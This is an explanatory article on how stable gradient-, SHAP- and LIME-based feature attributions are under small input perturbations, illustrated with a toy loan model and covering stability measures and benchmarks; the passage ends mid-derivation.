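# Stability of feature attributions under small perturbations, and how to optimise it

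## What are feature attributions, and when is one called stable?

A feature attribution is a list of scores, one for each input feature of a machine-learning model, meant to show how much each feature mattered to one prediction. For an image classifier, the features are usually pixels. For a model that screens loan applications, they are form entries such as savings or income. An explanation method is the procedure that computes the scores. An attribution is stable if it changes little when the input changes slightly.

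Feature attributions are often unstable. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) showed that a change to an image too small for the eye to notice can move the high attribution scores to a different part of the image without changing the predicted label. Researchers have since tried to measure and explain this instability, and to train models that show less of it.

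### A loan application as a list of scores

Suppose a lender's model looks at savings $s$, income $m$ and age $a$, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and computes an approval score

$$f(s, m, a) = s\,m + 0.15\,s + 0.3\,a .$$

The model approves any application that scores above 0.5. It is invented and much simpler than anything a bank would use, so a reader can work out every number below by hand. An applicant with $s = 0.5$, $m = 0.4$ and $a = 0.8$ scores 0.515 and gets the loan.

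One possible attribution for this decision is the vector $I(x) = (0.55, 0.50, 0.30)$, where $x$ is the whole application and the entries are for savings, income and age, in that order. The same attribution can be written as the ranking "savings, income, age". The ranking is easier to read, but it omits that savings leads income by only 0.05.

### How the common methods compute the scores

The scores above are the **input gradient**. Nudge savings up by a tiny amount, keep everything else fixed, and see how much $f$ changes per unit of nudge; then do the same for each other feature. In symbols,

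$$I_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

For the applicant above, the slopes are $m + 0.15 = 0.55$ for savings, $s = 0.50$ for income, and 0.30 for age. If a classifier chooses among several classes, $f$ is the score of one class, normally the predicted one. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied the idea to image networks and called the result a saliency map. Some researchers keep the sign of each slope, while Ghorbani and colleagues take absolute values and divide by their sum, so that only relative sizes count.

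A slope describes the effect of a small change, which is not quite the same as a contribution. In a linear model the contribution of a feature is its weight times its value, and **gradient times input** carries this over to other models:

$$I_i(x) = x_i \,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

One drawback of multiplying by a feature's value, described in *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017), is that a feature whose value is zero always gets a score of zero. If black pixels have the value 0, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. The products also don't add up to the model's output unless the model is linear. For the loan applicant, they sum to 0.715, but the actual score is 0.515.

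**Integrated gradients**, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, repair the sum. The method needs a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It averages the slope of each feature along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance that feature travelled:

$$I_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

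The scores then add up exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. The averaging also helps at inputs where the function is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the plain gradient gives the model's only feature a score of 0, while integrated gradients give it a score of 1.

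With a baseline of all zeros, the three methods order the loan applicant's features in three different ways:

| Method | Savings | Income | Age | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.550 | 0.500 | 0.300 | savings, income, age |
| Gradient times input | 0.275 | 0.200 | 0.240 | savings, age, income |
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.100 | 0.240 | age, savings, income |

None of these is a miscalculation. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every such method defines importance through its own choices (a baseline, a path, a way to leave a feature out). Disagreement between methods is therefore different from instability, which we test by keeping the method fixed and perturbing the input.

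**SmoothGrad** starts from the suspicion that the slopes of a deep network fluctuate sharply over tiny distances, so that the gradient at any single point is partly accident. Smilkov and colleagues add random noise to the input $n$ times and average the gradients:

$$I(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \eta_k), \qquad \eta_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I_d).$$

Here $\nabla f$ is the gradient written as a vector, $I_d$ is the identity matrix, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. Judging by eye, they chose a $\sigma$ of 10 to 20 per cent of the input's range and saw little change beyond 50 samples. As the number of samples grows, this average approaches the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model, whose output at $x$ is the mean of $f$ over the noisy neighbours of $x$. Sarpong and Commey point out that this no longer holds if one averages absolute values instead,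 as some versions do. On the loan model, SmoothGrad returns the ordinary gradient plus some sampling noise, because the slopes vary at a constant rate and so their average over the noise is the slope at $x$.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced **SHAP**, which borrows the Shapley value from game theory. SHAP starts from the prediction expected when no feature is known, adds the features one at a time, and records how much the expected prediction changes at each step. These changes can depend on the order in which features are added, so a feature's score is its average change over all possible orders. If "unknown" means zero in the loan model, savings adds 0.075 when it comes before income and 0.275 when it comes after, so its score is 0.175. The scores again sum to the difference between the prediction and the starting value. The number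 of orders grows factorially with the number of features, so practical versions estimate the average from samples.

**LIME**, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), scores features without using the model's gradients. It generates variants of the input by switching off parts of it, such as words in a text or patches of an image. It then runs the model on each variant and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to variants close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. Because the variants are sampled randomly, LIME can return different scores for the same input. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this source of uncertainty separately.

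### Slopes, and how fast slopes change

Most of the theory of stability concerns gradient-based methods, and it needs one more object. The gradient is a list of slopes. The **Hessian** is a table of how quickly those slopes change as the input moves. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$,

$$H_{ij}(x) = \frac{\partial^2 f(x)}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j},$$

is the rate at which the slope for feature $i$ changes when feature $j$ increases. In the loan model the entry for savings and income is 1, so a fall of 0.03 in income lowers the gradient score of savings by 0.03. Every entry for age is 0, and nothing the applicant does to any feature moves age's score.

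A hillside is a fair picture. The gradient is the steepness underfoot, and the Hessian describes how much the steepness differs one pace away. On a flat ramp the Hessian is zero however steep the ramp is, while on bumpy ground its entries are large. For a small change $\delta$ to the input,

$$\nabla f(x + \delta) \approx \nabla f(x) + H(x)\,\delta .$$

If the attribution is the gradient, this formula gives how the attribution changes. "Input curvature" is the usual shorthand for the size of $H$.

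A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, so its Hessian has over 22 billion entries. In practice, researchers compute the Hessian's effect along a few directions instead of writing it out in full. The Hessian is also a problem for ReLU networks, the most common kind in this literature, because they consist of flat pieces joined at creases. It is zero within each piece and does not exist at the creases, where the slopes jump. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, while they search for a perturbation, and then apply that perturbation to the original network.

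### The standard test

The usual test of stability is a search for the worst case. Chen, Guo and colleagues, in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, write it as

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} \mathrm{Dist}\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_c f_c(x) = \arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta).$$

The formula describes a search for the change $\delta$, no larger than $\epsilon$, that alters the attribution most while leaving the predicted class $c$ the same. This search is called an attribution attack, and the limit $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. "Dist" is a measure of difference chosen by the researcher, and the choice matters a good deal.

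Such an attack works on the loan applicant's gradient. Raising savings by 0.03 and lowering income by 0.03 moves the approval score from 0.515 to 0.516, so the decision stands, but the gradient becomes $(0.52, 0.53, 0.30)$ and income is now the top feature. The attack fails against integrated gradients on the same model, because they rank the features in the same order for both applications.

The size of that change depends on the norm used to measure it. Chen and colleagues use the $\ell_2$ norm, or straight-line length, which gives about 0.042. Ghorbani and colleagues use the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single feature, which gives 0.03. The difference is small with three features. But with 150,528 features, changing each one by $\epsilon$ gives an $\ell_2$ length of about $388\,\epsilon$ and an $\ell_\infty$ length of only $\epsilon$, so a budget stated in one norm is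 not equivalent to the same number in the other.

Nobody can solve the problem exactly for real networks. Ghorbani and colleagues start at $x$ and take up to 300 small steps, each in a direction that increases the difference between the attributions. They clip the result whenever it leaves the budget, and keep the visited point that changes the attributions most while retaining the original label. Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, add to the search a penalty for drifting away from the original class. Both procedures need access to the model's internals. Neither can prove that there is no worse perturbation than the one it finds, so a failed attack is weak evidence of stability.

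The test requires the predicted class to stay the same because an attribution ought to change when the decision changes. This condition is loose, since a classifier's confidence can fall from 95 to 55 per cent without changing the class, and one could reasonably expect the attribution to look different. In a later part of their analysis, Chen and colleagues also bound the change in the model's outputs. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) goes further, arguing that small perturbations also test how robust the model's own predictions are, so the standard test mixes a property of the model with a property of the explanation method. It proposes a measure based on how similar the model's outputs are. Most of the literature still uses the standard test, and its results are best read as describing a model and a method together.

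### What kind of change

Random noise is a milder way to perturb an input than an attack. Ghorbani and colleagues use it as their baseline, shifting each pixel up or down by $\epsilon$ at random. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) bases its measure entirely on non-adversarial changes like these, and takes the average difference between attributions where the standard test takes the maximum. The average and the maximum can differ greatly because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a model's attribution may collapse in a few directions that random draws almost never point along. The maximum is the relevant figure if someone has a reason to search for those directions, and the average is relevant otherwise.

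Natural changes fall between adversarial perturbations and random noise. No one designs them to harm the attribution, but they aren't independent noise on each pixel either, and they need not fit inside a small budget. Repetto and colleagues test medical images with speckle noise from the sensor, JPEG compression artefacts, and reduced contrast like that from a different scanner setting. Rotation is the extreme case, because turning an image by a few degrees looks trivial but alters a great many pixel values. It also changes what stability should mean, since the highlighted region ought to turn with the picture. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) describes this requirement as equivariance, meaning that the attribution of the rotated image should match the rotated attribution of the original.

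Definitions in the literature are looser than the formula suggests. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) collects several, including one that requires similar explanations for similar inputs and another that requires only that explanations change little when *unimportant* features vary. The loan example meets the second definition, because changing age doesn't affect the gradient, but fails the first.

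Retraining changes the model while the input stays fixed, so Sengupta and colleagues treat consistency across model updates as a separate requirement from stability under small changes to the input. A model could meet one requirement and fail the other.

### Why the top of the list matters most

People rarely see the whole vector of attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that no user can be expected to understand a prediction from its weights if hundreds of features contribute to it, so LIME limits the number of features it reports. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who use explanation tools at work. Twenty-one named the set of top features as the most critical information, and they typically looked at the top five to ten. Eighteen also paid close attention to the order within that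 set, and one described checking whether salary ranks above credit score in loan approvals. The sample is small and comes from American companies, and the study concerns disagreement between methods, but a change in order matters to people who read attributions this way.

If the lender's threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.6, both versions of the loan application fail. If each refusal letter names the top-scored feature, one names savings and the other names income, although the two applicants are practically the same person. Neither letter is far wrong here, because the two slopes are nearly equal. The mistake is reporting which feature ranked first without reporting how small the gap was. Chen and colleagues mention credit risk assessment as a setting where the law can require explanations. An applicant who acts on the letter may spend a year working on the wrong item.

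A near-tie doesn't make every change in attribution acceptable. Ghorbani and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses the highlighted region of a scan to decide where to take a biopsy. If the attribution highlights a different region on an indistinguishable scan with the same diagnosis, the doctor could take the biopsy from the wrong place even though the diagnosis may well be right. Repetto and colleagues add that someone might manipulate attributions on purpose, to make a model that relies on irrelevant or biased features look clinically sound to an auditor.

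## How is stability measured, and why do the measures disagree?

The standard test is to find the perturbation that changes an attribution most, but it doesn't specify how to measure the change. Some researchers measure how far the scores move, and others check only whether the ranking of the features changes. Under the same perturbation, an attribution can be stable by one measure and unstable by the other.

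Suppose an explanation method gives four features the scores (0.50, 0.48, 0.46, 0.10), and the user sees only the top two features. One perturbation changes the scores to (0.90, 0.70, 0.46, 0.10). Two scores have risen a lot, but the top two features are the same. Another perturbation changes the original scores to (0.50, 0.45, 0.47, 0.10). No score has changed by more than 0.03, but the third feature has replaced the second in the top two.

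| Measure | Change to (0.90, 0.70, 0.46, 0.10) | Change to (0.50, 0.45, 0.47, 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.975 | 0.999 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Kendall rank correlation | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Straight-line distance is the $\ell_2$ norm of the difference between the two lists. **Cosine similarity** is the cosine of the angle between them, so doubling every score leaves it at 1. **Spearman's rank correlation** replaces each score with its rank and computes the ordinary correlation between the ranks. **Kendall's rank correlation** works through the features in pairs. For two lists $u$ and $v$ of $d$ scores without ties,

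$$\tau(u, v) = \frac{2}{d(d-1)} \sum_{i<j} \operatorname{sign}(u_i - u_j)\, \operatorname{sign}(v_i - v_j),$$

so a pair adds to the total if both lists agree on which feature is higher, and subtracts from it otherwise. Four features make six pairs, and the small perturbation reverses one of them, which gives $(5-1)/6 = 0.67$. **Top-k overlap** is the share of the original top $k$ features that are still in the top $k$.

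The large perturbation changes the attributions more when measured by distance or cosine similarity, but the other three measures show a change only for the small one. Dividing each list by its sum, as Ghorbani and colleagues do, reduces the distances to 0.13 for the large perturbation and 0.02 for the small one but doesn't change their order.

The measures disagree because the second and third scores differ by only 0.02. A change of length $0.02/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.014, can close this gap if it points in the right direction. The large perturbation points the other way and widens the gap to 0.24.

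*Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022) proves that, under certain conditions, higher cosine similarity goes with higher Kendall correlation in expectation. Individual cases can still differ, as in the table, where the higher cosine similarity goes with the lower Kendall correlation. The problem also occurs outside toy examples. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), which studies retrained models and repeated runs instead of perturbed inputs, finds that explanations can appear stable on measures based on magnitude despite substantial instability.

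Measures with the same name can also use different scales. Spearman's correlation normally runs from −1 to 1, with unrelated orderings near 0. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) sets negative values to 0, while a benchmark described below maps the whole range onto 0 to 1, so unrelated orderings score about 0.5. The chance level of top-k overlap also varies, because it equals $k$ divided by the number of features. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations* compares the top half of the words in a sentence, and two random orderings would share half of those words on average. For the top 1,000 pixels of a 224-by-224 image, they would share about 2 per cent.

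### When the highlight moves by one pixel

Top-k overlap counts only exact matches, so a near miss scores no better than a distant one. If an attack shifts every highlighted pixel one place to the left, the overlap can fall sharply even though a person would see the same highlighted region. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* that this makes attributions look more fragile than they are. They report that random noise can look as damaging as a purpose-built attack under the usual measures.

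Their remedy is to count near misses. Let $S_k$ be the top $k$ pixels before the perturbation and $T_k$ the top $k$ after it. Let $N_w(S_k)$ be every pixel within $w$ rows and $w$ columns of a pixel in $S_k$, so that $w = 1$ draws a 3-by-3 window around each one. Ordinary overlap is $|S_k \cap T_k|/k$. The locality-aware version comes in two forms:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|N_w(S_k) \cap T_k|}{k}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|S_k \cap N_w(T_k)|}{k}.$$

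Recall is the share of new top pixels that lie near an old one, and precision is the share of old top pixels that lie near a new one. For one attacked photograph of a flower, with $k = 1000$, ordinary overlap is 0.14. With a 3-by-3 window, recall is 0.25 and precision is 0.37. With a 5-by-5 window, recall rises to 0.40 and precision to 0.62. Before computing Spearman or Kendall rank correlations, Kamath and colleagues replace each pixel's score with the average over its window. They also propose a variant of the top-k measure that keeps the top pixels from bunching together.

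The choice of measure can change the conclusion. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, overlap after an attack is near 40 per cent, while precision with the 3-by-3 window is above 90 per cent. Some of that difference is built in, since a wider window can never lower the score. An MNIST image has only 784 pixels, and 3-by-3 windows around 100 of them would cover 900 if none overlapped. The windows overlap heavily when the top pixels cluster, but many pixels will still fall near a top pixel by chance. The 90 per cent figure would be easier to interpret alongside the score for randomly placed pixels. The objection is still a good one for images, but it doesn't apply to a loan form, where income isn't "next to" savings in any useful sense.

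### Rates of change and worst cases

Measures based on distance need some way to account for the size of the perturbation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide by it. Their **local Lipschitz estimate** is the fastest rate at which the attribution changes anywhere within $\epsilon$ of the input:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|I(x) - I(x')\|_2}{\|x - x'\|_2}.$$

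The search for this maximum is limited to 200 runs of the explanation method per input, or 40 for the slower LIME and SHAP. For one photograph of a dog, the search found a nearly identical image on which the model's probability for the breed went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient attribution looked very different. LIME and SHAP tended to be less stable than the gradient methods in these experiments.

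Small continuous changes make little sense for categorical data such as COMPAS, a set of records on criminal defendants, because there are no values between categories. For such data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola instead take the maximum over real test examples that lie within $\epsilon$ of each other. They warn that no value of the estimate is ideal for every purpose, so they use it only to compare methods.

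Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, drop the division. Their **maximum sensitivity** is the largest change in the attribution within a radius $r$:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \|I(x') - I(x)\|.$$

Maximum sensitivity can never exceed the local Lipschitz constant over the same neighbourhood multiplied by $r$. This bound is of little use near a crease in a ReLU network, where the gradient jumps. Suppose it jumps by 0.2. The Lipschitz estimate is about 200 for an input 0.001 from the crease and about 2,000 for an input 0.0001 from it, but the maximum sensitivity is 0.2 in both cases. A very high Lipschitz estimate may therefore mean that the attribution changes a great deal, or only that the input is close to a crease.

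Yeh and colleagues estimate maximum sensitivity by random sampling, which is convenient, but the largest change among a few dozen draws is only a lower bound on the true maximum. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) recommends the maximum alongside the average because one large deviation can matter in high-stakes settings. This is a sound reason to report the maximum, but sampling can miss the largest deviation.

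Researchers have not settled whether the rate or the maximum is the better measure. *Meta-evaluating stability measures* (2024) notes that an earlier axiom-based comparison of the two proposals gave no clear result. Newer work such as *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports both, along with one of the relative measures described next.

All the measures so far give a perfect score to an explanation that never changes, whether or not it reflects the model. A lender could print "savings, income, age" on every applicant's letter and score perfectly. Yeh and colleagues show formally that a constant explanation has the lowest possible sensitivity. A stability score therefore needs to be reported with a measure of faithfulness.

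### Relative to the input, the representation or the output

Comparing explanation methods by distance is awkward if one produces scores around 0.001 and another around 10. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, use the fractional change in each score instead. They also question the denominator. Two inputs may be close together and still lead the model to behave differently, in which case the attribution ought to differ too. Their **relative stability** measures share one form,

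$$\max_{x'} \frac{\left\| \dfrac{I(x) - I(x')}{I(x)} \right\|_p}{\max\big(D(x, x'),\, \epsilon_{\min}\big)},$$

where the division inside the norm goes feature by feature, $x'$ ranges over nearby inputs with the same predicted class, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Only $D$ varies:

- Relative input stability uses the fractional change in the input.
- Relative representation stability uses the fractional change in the activations of a hidden layer.
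- Relative output stability uses the change in the logits, the raw class scores that the model later converts into probabilities.

Higher values mean less stability, despite the names.

The earlier attack on the loan application shows how much the denominator matters. It shifts savings and income by 0.03 each, which changes their gradient scores by −5.5 and +6 per cent and gives both stability ratios a numerator of 0.081. For relative input stability, the denominator is the fractional change in the input, 0.096, so the ratio is 0.84, which looks unremarkable. For relative output stability, the denominator is the rise in the approval score, only 0.0006, so the ratio is 135.

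Despite that figure, the gradient gives the correct slopes for both applications. Those slopes differ even though the outputs are almost equal. Relative output stability gives its worst scores in directions where the output does not change at all, and there the arbitrary constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ sets the value. The numerator also has a weakness, because a feature whose score goes from 0.001 to 0.003 contributes a change of 200 per cent, however irrelevant it is to the prediction.

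Agarwal and colleagues tested six explanation methods and a random control on three tabular datasets, with 100 test points per dataset and 50 perturbations of each point. SmoothGrad was the most stable on the representation and output measures, ahead of the other methods by an average of 12.7 per cent. Of the three measures, relative input stability gave the lowest median value for every method, but the measures divide by quantities on different scales, so comparing their values is of little use.

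### Which inputs should get the same explanation?

To keep a network's own fragility from counting against the explanation method, Kiourti and colleagues, in *Rethinking Robustness*, redefine which inputs count as similar. For an input $x$ with predicted class $y$ and logit $F_y(x)$, the similar inputs are

$$S = \big\{\tilde{x} : |F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde{x})| \le \delta,\ \ \|\tilde{x} - x\|_2 \le \rho \big\}.$$

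The stability score is the average $\ell_2$ distance between the attribution of $x$ and the attributions of points drawn from $S$, where every input is close to $x$ and produces nearly the same logit.

Random noise is a poor way to find such inputs. In one example from Kiourti and colleagues, uniform noise of up to 0.05 per pixel caused the model to misclassify about half of the perturbed images, and noise of up to 0.06 caused it to misclassify 85 per cent. They instead train a generative adversarial network for each input. One network produces images, another tries to distinguish them from the original, and extra loss terms control the logit and the predicted class.

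The aim is reasonable, but the measure separates the method from the model less cleanly than intended. Kiourti and colleagues choose a large $\delta$ in their experiments and accept that the practical limit is then the point where the class would change, which is close to the old condition. The definition also uses only a single logit, so it could miss a rise in a rival class's logit. Even identical outputs don't imply identical behaviour. The outputs for the two loan applications are 0.0006 apart, so they pass any sensible version of the test, but the change in the gradient still comes from the model's slopes. Agarwal and colleagues would look inside the network for such differences, which requires access that an outside auditor may not have.

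### A benchmark with a filter

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, combine several of these ideas in one benchmark. They pair each image with a perturbed copy, discard the pair if the predicted class changes, and compare the attributions within each remaining pair. They present this filter as missing from earlier measures, although Ghorbani and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues already required an unchanged class. The benchmark also reports how many pairs pass the filter, which is more unusual.

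The suite scores each surviving pair in three ways. Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares the two attribution maps as pictures, patch by patch. Spearman correlation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, compares the full rankings. Jaccard overlap divides the number of top features the two maps share by the number that are top features in either, so a top-2 overlap of 0.5 becomes a Jaccard score of 0.33. The overall score is the plain average of the three.

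The benchmark covers 70,000 images from ImageNet, MS COCO and CIFAR-10, four network architectures and five perturbations: rotation, translation, brightening, random noise and JPEG compression. It tests four explanation methods, including GradientSHAP and Grad-CAM. GradientSHAP approximates SHAP by averaging gradients over randomly chosen baselines. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the activation maps of a late layer in the network. It then enlarges the resulting coarse heat map, which is 7 by 7 cells in this benchmark, to the size of the image.

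On average, only 0.1 per cent of pairs survive translation, 0.8 per cent survive brightness changes and 1.0 per cent survive JPEG compression, compared with 30.9 per cent for rotation and 34.5 per cent for noise. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that black borders, saturated pixels and compression blocks make the images too different from the models' training data. They also ran the models without fine-tuning them on each dataset. The JPEG figure is still surprising, since ImageNet's photographs are already JPEG files, and it may reflect the image processing as much as the models. The detailed tables in the supplement to *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (2026) don't match these averages, since their entries give about 49 per cent for rotation and 56 per cent for noise.

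The stability scores have the same problem. The table below compares the main paper's results, averaged over the three datasets, with averages of the supplement's entries.

| Method | Main paper | Supplement, all conditions | Supplement, rotation and noise only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.70 | 0.718 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 0.509 | 0.52 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.45 | 0.479 | 0.49 |
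| LIME | 0.34 | 0.407 | 0.39 |

The last column leaves out the three perturbations that almost no pairs survive. The methods rank in the same order in every column, so the ranking looks fairly reliable even if the exact values do not. The claim that rotation always destabilises attributions more than noise does is less well supported. In the supplement, integrated gradients and GradientSHAP are less stable under noise than under rotation on CIFAR-10, and so is LIME on MS COCO.

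The separate axes are more informative than the total. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM scores 0.97 for rank correlation but only 0.31 for Jaccard overlap. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar attribute this to its coarse map, which absorbs small disturbances even though its highlighted edges still move. So some of Grad-CAM's stability is a by-product of low resolution. Integrated gradients score 0.60 for rank correlation and 0.06 for Jaccard overlap. Undoing the rescaling turns 0.60 into an ordinary Spearman correlation of about 0.2, which is weak, so it is too generous to conclude, as the paper does, that the overall ordering survives while the top features do not.

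### Matching the measure to the question

If people will see a short list of features, top-k overlap is the natural measure, with k set to the length of that list. If they also read the list's order, a rank correlation within it is useful too. For image maps, the locality-aware version of top-k overlap is closer to what a viewer would notice, provided its chance level is reported with it. Distance is appropriate when someone uses the sizes of the scores, for instance to judge how much more savings counted than income. The Lipschitz estimate expresses that distance relative to the size of the input change, which is useful for comparing methods but hard to interpret for a single input.

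Whether stability is measured by the worst case or the average matters as much as the formula used. Researchers trying to tell a fragile attribution method from a fragile model should hold the model's output fixed, or at least report how much it changed. Even when the output is fixed, the model's gradients can change.

None of these measures shows how close a ranking is to changing. That depends on the gaps between scores, which a more recent measure, ranking thickness, averages over a neighbourhood of the input. Methods that use random sampling, such as LIME, need to be run twice on the same input first, to check how much their scores vary without a perturbation. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* uses the spread of scores caused by this randomness to find how far down the list a ranking can be trusted. If only the first three places can be trusted, a change in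 fourth place after a perturbation may be sampling noise.

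## Why can an attribution change while the prediction stays the same?

Even without sampling noise, an attribution can change when the model's output hardly does. A prediction depends on the value of the model's function at the input, whereas a gradient attribution depends on the function's slopes there. The slopes can change a lot over a distance too short for the value to change much.

### A ripple on a plane

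Take a model with two features:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 + 0.01 \sin(100\,x_1).$$

The first two terms form a tilted plane. The sine adds a ripple that changes the output by at most 0.01, which would be almost invisible on a graph. The gradient is $(1 + \cos(100\,x_1),\ 1)$, so the score of $x_1$ swings between 0 and 2 while the score of $x_2$ stays at 1.

| $x_1$ | Change in output since $x_1 = 0$ | Gradient | Top feature |
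|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (2, 1) | $x_1$ |
| 0.010 | 0.018 | (1.54, 1) | $x_1$ |
| 0.016 | 0.026 | (0.97, 1) | $x_2$ |
| $\pi/100 \approx 0.031$ | 0.031 | (0, 1) | $x_2$ |

The ranking first flips just past $x_1 = \pi/200$, which is about 0.016. At $\pi/100$, the score of $x_1$ has fallen from 2 to 0, while the output has risen by only 0.031. Lowering $x_2$ by $\pi/100$ returns the output to exactly its starting value, but the gradient stays at $(0, 1)$ because it doesn't depend on $x_2$.

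A ripple $A\sin(\omega x)$ has height $A$, slopes of up to $A\omega$ and curvature of up to $A\omega^2$, which here are 0.01, 1 and 100. A ripple with a hundredth of the height and a hundred times the frequency would change the slopes just as much, and would flip the ranking within a hundredth of the distance. Limiting how much the output varies therefore does not limit how much the gradient varies. Ordinary training penalises wrong outputs but does not directly penalise irregular slopes.

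### Why the slopes move first

Suppose the input moves in a straight line from $x$ to $x + \delta$. At a fraction $t$ of the way, the gradient is changing at the rate $H(x + t\delta)\,\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian. Adding up these changes leads to the approximation introduced earlier:

$$\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x) = \int_0^1 H(x + t\delta)\,\delta\; dt \;\approx\; H(x)\,\delta,$$

which is good if the Hessian barely varies along the way. The corresponding formula for the output is

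$$f(x+\delta) - f(x) \approx \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H(x)\,\delta .$$

For a small step $\delta$, the output changes by approximately $\nabla f(x)^\top\delta + \tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian of $f$ at $x$. The first term is zero if the step is at right angles to the gradient. For a step of length $\epsilon$, the second term is at most $\tfrac12\|H\|\epsilon^2$ in size, while the gradient can change by up to about $\|H\|\epsilon$. If $\|H\| = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, these limits are 0.005 for the output and 1 for the gradient.

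In the attack on the loan application, the approval score had nearly equal slopes with respect to savings and income, so raising one and lowering the other by the same amount barely changed the score. But this moved the two slopes in opposite directions, which reversed their ranking.

The approximation $H(x)\,\delta$ can fail badly. In the ripple model, the only Hessian entry that is not zero everywhere is $-100\sin(100\,x_1)$, which is zero at $x_1 = 0$. The approximation therefore gives no change there, yet the ranking flips 0.016 away because the curvature reaches 100 in magnitude close by. Judging stability requires the curvature over the whole neighbourhood.

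### Which pairs of features flip

Chen and colleagues express the distance between two features' scores as the gap, $h(x, i, j) = I_i(x) - I_j(x)$, and the pair flips when the gap changes sign. If $H_i$ is the row of the Hessian for feature $i$, a small step changes the gap to about

$$h(x, i, j) + \big(H_i(x) - H_j(x)\big)\cdot\delta .$$

The shortest step that closes the gap goes directly against $H_i - H_j$ and has length $h / \|H_i - H_j\|$. A pair therefore flips easily if its gap is small or if the two slopes respond very differently to the same step. Large curvature does not affect the ranking when both slopes rise and fall together. Replacing the denominator with its largest value nearby gives a distance within which the pair cannot flip, which is the basis of the certificates discussed later. For the ripple, this safe distance is 0.01, and the flip occurs at 0.016.

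For the loan applicant, the order of savings and income can flip well before the decision does. Savings leads income by 0.05 and their rows differ by $\sqrt{2}$, so a step of 0.035 is enough to bring them level. The order of savings and age is much more stable. Savings leads age by 0.25, and only a change in income can close that gap. Income would have to fall by 0.25, about seven times the first step, and that change alone would lower the approval score to 0.39 and turn the approval into a refusal.

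An image with 150,528 attribution scores likely has many near-ties around rank 1,000. This probably makes top-1,000 overlap easy to disturb, regardless of the curvature.

### What a single neuron can and cannot show

Ghorbani and colleagues look for the simplest model with an unstable attribution. A linear model $w^\top x$ won't do, because its gradient is $w$ everywhere. They add a non-linear function $g$, so that the score is $g(w^\top x)$ and the gradient is $w\,g'(w^\top x)$. A small step then changes each feature's score by the fraction

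$$\frac{(w^\top\delta)\; g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)} .$$

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) uses the same one-layer model to show that the largest value of $|g''|$ and the size of $w$ control the stability of the gradient. The stability of integrated gradients depends on both of these and on the distance to the baseline.

However, the fraction is the same for every feature, so all the scores grow or shrink together and their order by absolute size cannot change. Dividing the scores by their sum removes the change. The one-neuron model can therefore explain why attributions change in size, but it can't explain why high scores move to a different part of an image.

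At least two neurons with different weights are needed for that. The gradient of a two-layer network is

$$\nabla f(x) = \sum_j v_j\, g'(w_j^\top x)\, w_j ,$$

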